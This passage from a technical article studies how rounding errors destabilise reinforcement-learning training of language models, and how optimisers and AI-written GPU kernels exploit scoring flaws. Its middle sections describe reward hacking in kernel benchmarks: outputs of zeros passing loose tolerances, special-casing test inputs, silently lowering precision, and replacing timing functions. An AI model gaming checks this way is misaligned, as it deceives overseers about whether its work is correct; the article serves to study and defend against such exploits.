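| List functions | 1.7B | 66.8% | 52.3% |

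The average gain depends heavily on the zebra puzzles. The published results imply that the other 22 pairs gained only about 2.5 points on average. The difference between two results on 512 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, and several comparisons used one run per method, so many of the individual gains could be due to chance.

On some tasks, ordinary rounding mainly delayed learning. In Nim, Fair Cast led by 10 to 30 points for the first 100 steps, but the two methods finished with almost the same score. On MATH, the larger model scored 5.5 points higher with Fair Cast than with ordinary rounding at step 150, but slightly lower at step 300.

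Nazemi and colleagues give independent evidence for the same mechanism, which they call weight sticking. When the sampler and trainer agreed exactly, 0.6% of BF16 weights and 4.7% of FP16 weights changed in the first optimiser step. They then simulated formats with BF16's range and one, two or three more significant bits. Each extra bit made learning faster, and with three it closely followed FP16.

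Stochastic rounding also matched FP16's learning speed in models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Doubling the learning rate in BF16 sped up learning similarly, but at the same reward the policy had moved about 1.5 times as far from the reference model. Ordinary BF16 usually caught up on the AIME tests later in training, which suggests that its main drawback in these experiments was slower learning.

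### The collapse on zebra puzzles

In zebra puzzles, the model uses a list of clues to work out which person, drink or nationality belongs to each house. With ordinary rounding, accuracy rose to about 57% in roughly 20 steps and then fell in all three runs, to an average of 33%. Between steps 30 and 60, responses grew towards the limit of 2,048 tokens while the training reward fell. At the worst points, 47% to 89% of test responses were cut off.

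Gao and Gao tested whether the reward was too lenient towards unfinished responses by adding a penalty for reaching the limit. Accuracy still fell, to 45%. That is higher than the average without the penalty, so the penalty may have reduced the decline.

A run with an FP32 sampler ended at 69%, which is better evidence that rounding was responsible. Three of the four Fair Cast runs stayed close to the FP32 run and ended between 62% and 70%. The fourth, which repeated the seed of an earlier run, stayed between 53% and 63% for 130 steps and then fell to 34% in the last 15. Fair Cast therefore did not reliably prevent a collapse, and something other than the lag may have caused this one.

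The reported average gain of 6.1 points across the 25 pairs appears to use the better of the two runs with the same seed. Using the run that fell would reduce the average to just under 5 points.

Gao and Gao attribute the longer responses to rewards that came from a model the policy no longer matched. The FP32 comparison supports the link to rounding, but the experiment does not show why the lag made responses longer instead of changing them in some other way.

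### When the lag helps

In the list functions task, the model has to infer a rule from examples. By step 29 of the Fair Cast run, it had stopped explaining its reasoning and gave answers with a median length of 13 characters, and its accuracy levelled off at 52%. With ordinary rounding, the model kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens and reached 67%.

Here the lag acted as a regulariser, a limit on how quickly the policy could commit to a change that raised the reward in the short term. Gao and Gao restored it deliberately by sending the sampler a moving average of the master weights:

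$$m_t=(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}+\alpha\,\theta_t$$

In this formula, $\theta_t$ is the master weight after step $t$, $m_t$ is the average that the trainer rounds and sends, and $\alpha$ sets the delay to about $1/\alpha$ steps. With $\alpha=0.05$, a delay of about 20 steps, two runs reached 71% accuracy and kept their full derivations. With a delay of about 100 steps, accuracy was 67%, the same as with ordinary rounding.

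Unlike the lag from rounding, this delay does not depend on the size of each weight. But it adds a setting that engineers have to choose, and Gao and Gao could not say in advance which tasks need it.

### Different scores from the saved checkpoint

Training software often saves the FP32 master weights as the finished model, although the rewards during training came from the rounded copy. Gao and Gao evaluated both versions. At step 99 of a run with ordinary rounding, the rounded copy scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a programming test, while the master weights scored 9.1%. Of nine such runs, five had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, and two still had a gap that large at the end. With Fair Cast, the two versions stayed within 3 points of each other at every checkpoint in 12 runs.

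These results seem to conflict with the single-step test, in which the FP32 weights were far better than the rounded copy. One possible explanation is that the lag makes the master weights overshoot, as well as delaying improvement. The master and the copy are identical before the first update. If the copy then barely changes, the responses keep showing the same weaknesses, so the optimiser keeps pushing the master weights in the same direction before the effects of earlier updates appear in the responses.

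The gap reappears when someone converts the saved weights to a format that preserves these untested changes. Gao and Gao converted the same master weights in four ways:

| Test and rounding during training | BF16 | FP8, converted from BF16 | FP16 | FP8, converted from FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, ordinary | 58.5% | 60.4% | 16.5% | 28.1% |
| HumanEval+, Fair Cast | 64.6% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 61.0% |
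| Countdown, ordinary | 21.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Rounding to BF16 first removes the same small weight changes that rounding removed during training, so even the 8-bit version scores about as well as the sampler's copy. FP16 keeps more of these changes. On HumanEval+, the FP16 version's responses averaged 1,679 tokens, compared with 344 in BF16. For models trained with ordinary rounding, Gao and Gao therefore recommend evaluating the copy that the sampler used, and evaluating the model again before deploying it in FP16 or resuming training from the FP32 weights.

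Rounding weights to BF16 can also undo changes made during supervised fine-tuning. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) studied ternary models, which store every weight as −1, 0 or +1 times a common scale. Fine-tuning updates a higher-precision version of each weight, and the ternary value changes only when that version crosses a threshold. After a one-billion-parameter Falcon-E model was trained at a low learning rate, converting its higher-precision weights to BF16 undid 96.3% of the changes from zero to a nonzero value.

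The conversion lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 0.8% when answers had to be in the trained format, but only to 47.1% when a correct final number counted in any format. At the learning rate the model's developers recommend, which is 160 times higher, the conversion made no detectable difference. The FP32 version did better in the low-rate experiment because training had used it to compute the loss. In Gao and Gao's runs with ordinary rounding, the rewards and gradients came from the BF16 copy instead.

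## Cases in which the optimiser did exploit the arithmetic

None of the failed training runs described so far clearly shows an optimiser exploiting a numerical error to score well. The ByteDance team proposed this explanation for one run, but misdirected updates could also account for the measurements from that run. Evidence from other fields is stronger. Since at least the 1990s, search processes have raised their scores by exploiting overflow, coarse simulation steps and, more recently, loose tolerances.

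### Errors in simulated physics

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best ones. It selects designs by score alone, so a design that exploits a fault in the scoring program can spread through the population as easily as a good design.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such faults. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each plane hooked a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusted the pressure on the drums. It had to stop the plane without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created a force too large for the simulator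 to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity. Integers typically roll over instead, so the simulator may have converted the force to an integer.

Karl Sims's simulated swimmers exploited an error that would exist even without rounding. A simulator advances time in steps of length $h$, and the simple Euler method treats speed and force as constant within each step. For a weight oscillating on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

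$$1+(h\omega)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the angular frequency of the oscillation. The true energy stays constant. If $h\omega=0.01$, the simulated energy grows by 1% over 100 steps, but if the weight oscillates ten times as fast, it grows by a factor of 2.7. Sims's simulator was more complex, but its errors also grew with fast motion. The creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

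In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which let them sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back up, and this let them vibrate across the floor. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and changed the rule for the time step.

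In all three cases, the evolving design controlled the size of the error, through the braking force, the speed of the twitching or the number of cells.

### A linear network that computes nonlinear functions

In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster exploited rounding on purpose. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Stacking such layers should add nothing, because

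$$W_3(W_2(W_1x))=(W_3W_2W_1)\,x$$

and the product of the three weight matrices is just another matrix. Neural networks therefore apply a nonlinear function between layers. Foerster left it out and relied on underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero.

The smallest positive FP32 number at full precision is $m=2^{-126}$, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number is $2^{-149}$ higher, so the gap between zero and $m$ is $2^{23}$ (about 8 million) times as wide as the gap above $m$. Computers can fill the lower gap with less precise values called denormal numbers. TensorFlow, the software Foerster used, turned these off for everything except matrix multiplication, so other operations returned zero whenever the result was smaller than $m$.

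The total therefore depends heavily on the order of addition. The exact sum of 2.5$m$, −1.6$m$ and $m$ is 1.9$m$. Adding the first two gives 0.9$m$, which becomes zero, so the total is $m$. Adding the last two first gives −0.6$m$, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5$m$.

Foerster's network classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. It divided the first layer's outputs by $2^{125}$. Outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 then fell below $m$ in magnitude and became zero, while larger outputs stayed nonzero. This threshold provided the nonlinearity that the network otherwise lacked. The network multiplied its final outputs by $2^{125}$ to restore their normal size.

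Training with gradients from backpropagation does not find this effect, because backpropagation differentiates the mathematical formula for each operation. The formula for addition has no threshold at $m$, so the computed gradient is that of a truly linear network.

Evolution strategies measure the effect of changing the weights instead. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) had presented the method six months earlier. In its basic form, it estimates the gradient as

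$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $\epsilon_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is the size of the change and $F$ is the score. Running the network gives $F$, so the estimate includes every effect of the arithmetic.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
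| Evolution strategies, with values near $m$ | Above 99% | 96.7% |

The comparison changes both the training method and the size of the numbers, and Foerster reports no run with evolution strategies at ordinary sizes. Underflow is still the likely cause of the gain, because a better training method cannot make a truly linear network compute anything that a single linear layer can't. However, Foerster deliberately scaled the values to the range where underflow occurs, so the experiment shows that a search can use rounding but doesn't show that it would find such an effect without that help.

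Reinforcement learning for language models combines the two approaches. The trainer differentiates the log-probabilities with backpropagation but treats the reward as a measured number, as evolution strategies do. Training can therefore find and exploit an error in the reward. It is less likely to exploit rounding inside the trainer, as the ByteDance team suggested, because the gradient has no term for how changing the weights would alter that rounding.

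### How a wrong kernel passes a test

The clearest recent cases involve language models that write GPU kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test with 250 PyTorch programs. A model tries to write a faster replacement for each program, and a checker compares the two versions' outputs on random inputs.

To allow for differences in rounding, KernelBench accepts an output $\hat y$ in place of the reference output $y$ if

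$$|y-\hat y|\le\tau+\tau|\hat y|$$

for every element. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, give the tolerance $\tau$ as 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. If the kernel returns only zeros, the rule becomes $|y|\le\tau$. The kernel then passes any problem whose correct outputs are all smaller than the tolerance.

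Agarwal and colleagues found four such problems among the first 60:

| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in FP32 | Zeros pass in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

The softmax problem converts each row of 393,216 numbers into positive values that add up to 1, so the average value is about 0.0000025, or one four-thousandth of the BF16 tolerance.

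Two wrong kernels passed this problem in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. Its typical output was about 0.001, which is 384 times too large but well within the tolerance. It scored a speedup of 1.741, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The team investigated it because no kernel could move the required data that fast.

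The models were not undergoing reinforcement learning when they wrote these kernels. A mistake that skips work often makes a kernel faster, so choosing the fastest kernel that passes will favour such mistakes if the checker misses them. Training with the same score as a reward would make these mistakes more common.

Some training rewards use a similar rule. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a reward that accepts a kernel if its largest absolute error is below 0.001 and then measures its speed. A kernel that returned zeros would pass this check on the softmax and Frobenius norm problems.

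### Exploits that do not depend on arithmetic

Many inflated speedups have other causes. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their system's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when they excluded flawed problems. Only nine of the nearly 90 excluded problems had outputs that were too small. Most had an inefficient reference program that a correct kernel could easily beat.

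*Kevin* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning on KernelBench, reports a memory bug in the checker. The tested kernel could receive memory that still held the reference program's answer and pass even if it computed only part of the output. The developers fixed this by running the tested kernel first.

Other kernels exploit the choice of test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. A kernel written by GPT-5.5 checked for the test's exact input size and returned inputs of that size unchanged, for a 374-fold speedup. For other sizes, it computed ReLU correctly.

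### Trading precision for speed

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents at NVIDIA that repeatedly wrote and improved kernels for 235 problems. Their checks flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, as reward hacking. The most common exploit, found in 259 of these, was to compute in a lower precision, such as FP16 instead of FP32, and convert the result back. In 134, the agents replaced functions such as those that measured the running time.

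GPUs can compute much faster in FP16. A single rounding to FP16 changes a value near 1 by up to about 0.0005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01 or 0.001 but can exceed one of 0.0001. A loose tolerance therefore rewards the kernel for removing precision that the task was meant to preserve.

Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the input and output formats match the specification and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems do not need 32 bits. Whether lowering precision counts as an optimisation or an exploit therefore depends on the specification.

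Zhang and colleagues found a less obvious trade between accuracy and speed in a kernel that normalises its inputs. It calculates the variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}[X]^2$$

which needs only one pass through the data. The safer method first computes the mean and then averages the squared distances from it. The one-pass formula can fail because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. For a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 0.01, the first term is 1,000,000.01, but FP32 numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart. The computer stores 1,000,000, and the calculated variance is zero.

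On the standard inputs, this kernel's error was below 0.0001. The largest error rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, and to 0.089 when they multiplied them by 0.01. They note that models often choose the one-pass formula because it is faster. Human programmers use it too, so the models may be copying a common mistake instead of exploiting the test.

### How benchmark designers responded

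METR, which evaluates AI systems, pointed out the problem of small outputs in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), soon after KernelBench appeared. It removed 45 of the 250 problems, including those whose outputs all fell between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding can dominate the comparison.

KernelBench's developers tried to repair such problems instead of removing them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes changing the calculations that had reduced outputs to almost zero and widening the choice of random inputs. They also enlarged many inputs to make timings more reliable. Longer softmax rows have smaller outputs, so this may have made the softmax problem easier to exploit.

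The simplest repair is to lower the tolerance, but a tolerance set too low can reject correct results. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced it from 0.01 to 0.0001 and described the new value as matching FP16 precision. However, FP16 numbers near 1 are about 0.001 apart, so even a correctly rounded FP16 result could fail. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.001 for FP32 because they expected long sums to produce errors of about 0.0006 when kernels add numbers in different orders.

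Lin and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each test. They run the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measure the absolute tolerance it needs and add a 25% margin. Their checker also rejects outputs that are all zero when the correct answer is not.

Agarwal and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the whole output:

$$\frac{\|\hat y-y\|}{\|y\|}<0.02$$

where $\|y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared elements. An output of all zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are. They also check known properties of the answer, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. Either check would reject both wrong softmax kernels.

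Relative errors can also be misleading. In an early version, dividing by values as small as 10⁻¹² made three correct kernels appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. Agarwal and colleagues also nearly repeated KernelBench's mistake in their own benchmark, where the largest output of one draft problem was only 0.0125, just above the BF16 tolerance.

Other designers test more inputs. Zhang and colleagues multiply the standard inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) varied the input sizes and compared the results with a 64-bit reference. This method caught all nine faulty kernels that had passed an ordinary check, and it accepted all 15 correct ones. Sarkar had planted the faults, so the experiment shows which faults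 ordinary checks can miss but not how often models make them.

Some checks need no tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that 39.5% of the kernels in one accepted collection were wrong under any tolerance, for example because they crashed, hid invalid values or gave a different answer on each run. *AutoKernel* (2026) requires three runs on the same input to match bit for bit. This check finds timing faults between parallel processors, but it would also reject a kernel whose results vary only because of harmless rounding. It would accept the easiest exploits, such as a kernel that always returns zeros, because their output is repeatable.

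*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the new kernel inside a complete model and checks the model's accuracy. This tests whether a numerical difference matters in use, but it may miss differences that matter only in training. For example, in the experiments with compiled code, changing where the trainer rounded the position encoding prevented collapse, even though in one model it barely changed the average disagreement.

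### What makes an error exploitable

Write the measured reward for a response $y$ as

$$r=f(y)+e(y,c)$$

where $f(y)$ is the correct reward and $e$ is the error. The conditions $c$, such as the server's load, vary independently of the response. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the average policy update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\big(f(y)+\bar e(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],\qquad \bar e(y)=\mathbb{E}_c[e(y,c)]$$

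Only the average error for each response, $\bar e(y)$, affects this update. If this average is the same for every response, it cancels out like a baseline. An error is exploitable only if it recurs when the same response is scored again and depends on something the policy controls.

The zero-output kernel meets both conditions, because it passes every time and the policy decides what the kernel returns. The same trick works on other problems with small outputs, so the policy can learn it as a general strategy.

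The optimiser usually can't exploit an error caused by the other requests in a server's batch. The error can change a reward, but if it is unrelated to the content of the responses, the policy can't learn which ones will benefit. The same response may gain in one batch and lose in another.

Rounding a finished score to BF16 is an intermediate case. The error is repeatable and depends on the response, so a policy could in principle aim for scores just above a rounding boundary. For scores between 4 and 8, this would gain at most about 0.016. Two similar responses can also fall on opposite sides of a boundary, which makes the pattern of errors hard to learn. GRPO's division can enlarge the gain but does not make the pattern easier to learn.

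Independent noise that averages zero gives the policy nothing to learn, though it can still decide a single selection through the winner's curse.

A policy may be able to exploit measurement noise if it controls how much the measurements vary. Suppose two kernels are equally fast on average, but the measured speed has a standard deviation of 1% for one and 5% for the other. If a system keeps the best of eight measurements of each kernel and the noise is normally distributed, the first kernel will appear on average about 1.4% faster than it is, and the second about 7.1% faster. Training could then favour unstable kernels, even though the errors in individual measurements average zero.

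## Telling rounding error from learning and from reward hacking

A policy can learn to exploit an error if the error recurs and the policy can trigger it. Other errors act as noise or shift the weights steadily in one direction. The training curve alone rarely shows which is happening. The table compares the clearest cases, including two in which the main problem was not rounding.

| Where the error enters | What enlarges it | What the curves show | What it was or could be mistaken for | Experiment that best identified the cause |
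|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, through a tiny prediction bonus in ALFWorld | Division by the group's standard deviation | Task success falls to 1% | A task that is too hard | Removing the division |
| Selection of instructions on 16 questions | Keeping the best of several noisy scores | Best score rises more than held-out accuracy | Learning | Scoring on held-out questions |
| Tolerance in a GPU kernel test | Choosing the fastest kernel that passes | Measured speed jumps | A better kernel | Checking whether softmax rows add up to 1 |
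| Probability ratio, with an FP32 trainer and a BF16 sampler | Clipping | Reward stays near −100 | Distorted advantages | Widening the clipping limits |
| Token probabilities from ordinary sampler kernels | Feedback through new responses | Reward falls while average divergence stays flat | Bad settings or reward hacking | Rerunning with VeXact |
| Position encoding, with only one program compiled | Feedback through new responses | Accuracy rises, then collapses | BF16 being too coarse | Aligning the rounding of that operation |
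| Choice of experts | Comparison of nearly equal scores | Reward collapses after 60 to 120 steps | A poorly chosen learning rate | Replaying the sampler's choices |
| Weights copied to the sampler | A rounding threshold | Responses grow longer while reward falls | Reward hacking through length | Running the sampler in FP32 |

### Four explanations of a changing curve

When a model has learned, its responses also score better on new prompts and with an independent scorer. Reward hacking raises the measured reward without improving those other scores. Biased drift is a steady movement of the weights caused by numerical error, regardless of which responses earned the reward. Differences that would disappear or reverse with new random draws are due to chance.

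Reward hacking by definition raises the measured training reward, so a sustained fall in that reward points to another cause. The reward fell in the VeXact comparison and in the zebra puzzles, so ordinary reward hacking is an unlikely explanation for either. Held-out accuracy is no help here, because it can fall with or without reward hacking. A rising reward is harder to interpret, since learning, hacking and luck can all produce one.

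Random and exploitable errors in a checker also tend to leave different curves. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty checkers. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones at random, the average reward gap between correct and wrong responses shrinks from 1 to

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, $J$ is 0.7. The model still tends to learn in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. This tolerance depends on the model, as Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

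Errors that the policy could trigger did far more damage. On controlled arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin's formula splits the expected update for a token into drift and signal. Drift is the mean advantage times the mean score function, where the score function $s_a=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$ is the direction that makes token $a$ more likely. Signal is the covariance of the advantage and the score function. Both are computed over tokens drawn from the sampler's policy, $\mu$, and the drift is zero if the sampler and the trainer assign the same token probabilities.

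Suppose the trainer gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampler gives them 0.52 and 0.48. The reward is always 1, so there is nothing to learn. With the second action's logit (its raw score) held fixed, the score function for the first action's logit is +0.5 when the sampler draws the first action and −0.5 when it draws the second. The expected gradient is

$$0.52\times0.5+0.48\times(-0.5)=0.02$$

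It would be zero if both programs used 0.5. Training therefore makes the first action more likely even though both actions earn the same reward.

If only the first action earned a reward, the expected gradient would be 0.26, and drift would account for about 0.01 of it (0.52 × 0.02). Drift is therefore a small part of the update when the choice of token affects the reward, but it can be the whole update when it doesn't.

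A single batch may not reveal the drift. Each draw in the constant-reward example contributes +0.5 or −0.5, so the average of 625 draws has a typical random error of 0.02, as large as the drift. But the drift has the same direction in every batch, while the sign of the random error varies.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with slightly altered weights in the sampler. When the sampler kept receiving the trainer's new weights, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, which make the average reward positive, and most stable with rewards centred within each group. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. This fits the drift explanation, because the trainer can eventually match a fixed sampler but not one that moves with it. The instability with negative rewards and a fixed sampler probably has a different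 cause.

Their remedy, score centring, subtracts the mean score function:

$$\tilde s_a=s_a-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu}[s_b]$$

In the example, the two values become 0.48 and −0.52, and the expected gradient is 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0. The exact calculation needs the sampler's probability for every vocabulary entry, which takes up about 608 kilobytes per token for Qwen3. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens and estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. This added less than 1% to the running time.

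They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with samplers of decreasing numerical precision. With 8-bit arithmetic and a 4-bit cache for earlier tokens, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% accuracy and truncated importance weights 51%. With a less precise mix of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, score centring reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

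Score centring removes only the drift, so its success is strong evidence that drift caused these collapses. But Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe and used short responses, so the evidence for ordinary BF16 training is indirect. With score centring, the signal is still measured on the sampler's responses. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, combining score centring with importance weights worked better than score centring alone.

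### The dispute over cause

Mismatch and collapse often appear together, and researchers disagree about which causes the other. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows as optimisation proceeds, so engineers should control it by making smaller updates.

When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on mathematics problems with one update per batch, its accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise. The gradients grew even though the model had already learned much of the training data. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small, which would not have happened if the mismatch depended only on the software.

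Staying stable past step 300 is a weak test in this comparison, because a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs roughly ten times as many steps to move the weights as far. Zhang and colleagues note that the slow run's progress surged around step 1,500, so it did not simply follow the fast run at a tenth of the speed.

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment avoids part of this difficulty by starting at the full learning rate, then halving it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the responses suddenly lengthen, based on results from two models. The average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. For the 4-billion-parameter model, halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. The method also stabilised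 an FP16 run that had collapsed at a constant learning rate.

They also derive a limit on the gradient error that the mismatch causes:

$$\|\nabla J_{\text{actual}}-\nabla J\|\le 2B\,\Delta_{\max}\,T^2$$

Here $T$ is the response length, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the two programs' distributions for one token, and $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the score function. Tripling the response length raises the bound on the error ninefold, but the actual error may grow much more slowly.

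These experiments changed the optimisation, so they can show that the size of the updates affects both the mismatch and the collapse. They cannot show that training would collapse without a mismatch, because no run used a matched sampler. According to the paper's analysis, halving the learning rate cuts the penalty from random gradient noise to a quarter, but it halves both the effect of bias and the model's progress. A lower rate therefore reduces drift from bias relative to learning only if it also keeps the weights in a region where the mismatch is small, as Zhang and colleagues suggest it does.

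A small measured mismatch can also be misleading. Gao and Gao point out that lowering the learning rate shrinks the measured ratio but widens the hidden gap between the master weights and the sampler's copy, because rounding removes more of the updates.

Researchers who blame precision or implementation changed the arithmetic instead. VeXact and the aligned position encoding both prevented collapses without a lower learning rate. The mismatch was therefore necessary for those collapses, at least over the length of the runs, but the same mismatch might not cause a collapse at every learning rate. The compiled-code experiments included a stable zero-mismatch run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that collapsed in *Beyond Precision*. Testing whether that collapse also needed a mismatch would require a zero-mismatch run with the *Beyond Precision* settings.

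*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* takes a third position, that distorted token weights make the mismatch grow. Its main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B with clipping applied to whole responses, and the mismatch did not grow abnormally in this set-up. Multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3 made the mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Random token weights that averaged 1 had no such effect.

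The sampler and trainer software stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a biased training objective can enlarge an existing mismatch. It also shows that bias matters more than noise. The mismatch grew much more in the mixture-of-experts model, where the standard deviation of the importance weights rose from 0.014 to 0.027. In a dense model, it rose only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 over the same number of updates.

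All three sets of results make sense if rounding creates the initial disagreement and training determines how fast it grows. Either removing the disagreement or slowing its growth could then prevent a collapse, so the success of one remedy is not evidence against the other explanation. A direct test would run matched and unmatched samplers at both high and low learning rates, but *Beyond Precision* covers only unmatched samplers.

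### Random rewards that raised scores

Noise can also produce a curve that looks like learning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a random reward of 1 or 0. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

Shao and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often wrote Python code to work through a problem, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5% and accounted for almost half of the gain.

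The rewards carried no information about whether code was useful. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which can give random updates a consistent direction. With a clipping width of 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% cannot reach the upper limit, because that would require a probability of 108%. It can reach the lower limit of 72%, where clipping removes any gradient that would lower its probability further. Random upward and downward updates therefore no longer cancel, and behaviors that are already common can become more frequent.

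Three experiments tested this by removing clipping. One switched it off in the loss, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that the trainer made only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1. None reproduced the gain over 650 steps. However, repeated runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved by chance. The evidence for clipping is therefore weaker than the single comparison suggests.

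Shao and colleagues did not settle the exact mechanism in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect improved capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They derive bounds on the bias it introduces and conclude that this bias is not a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the policy less varied, but that this alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that such rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family.

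Chen and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues, who found that Qwen-Math models had probably seen MATH-500 material before, so random rewards may have strengthened memorised answers. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and attribute the gains from them to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Shao and colleagues' results are compatible with the memorisation explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards without correct labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

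The starting score also depended heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting.

Whichever mechanism is right, the random rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so a higher score after training with noisy rewards does not prove that the model learned from them.

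### Tests in order of cost

The easiest test is to re-score fixed outputs. Engineers can save responses from an early and a late checkpoint and score both sets several times, with different batch sizes and in FP32. If the difference between the checkpoints is no larger than the variation between repeated scorings, the change in the reward curve may come from the scorer. Stable scores rule out variable scoring as the main cause, but they don't rule out reward hacking. For example, a faulty test that accepts a kernel returning only zeros will accept it every time. A second, independent scorer can help detect reward hacking. Re-scoring does not detect errors in the probability ratio or the gradient.

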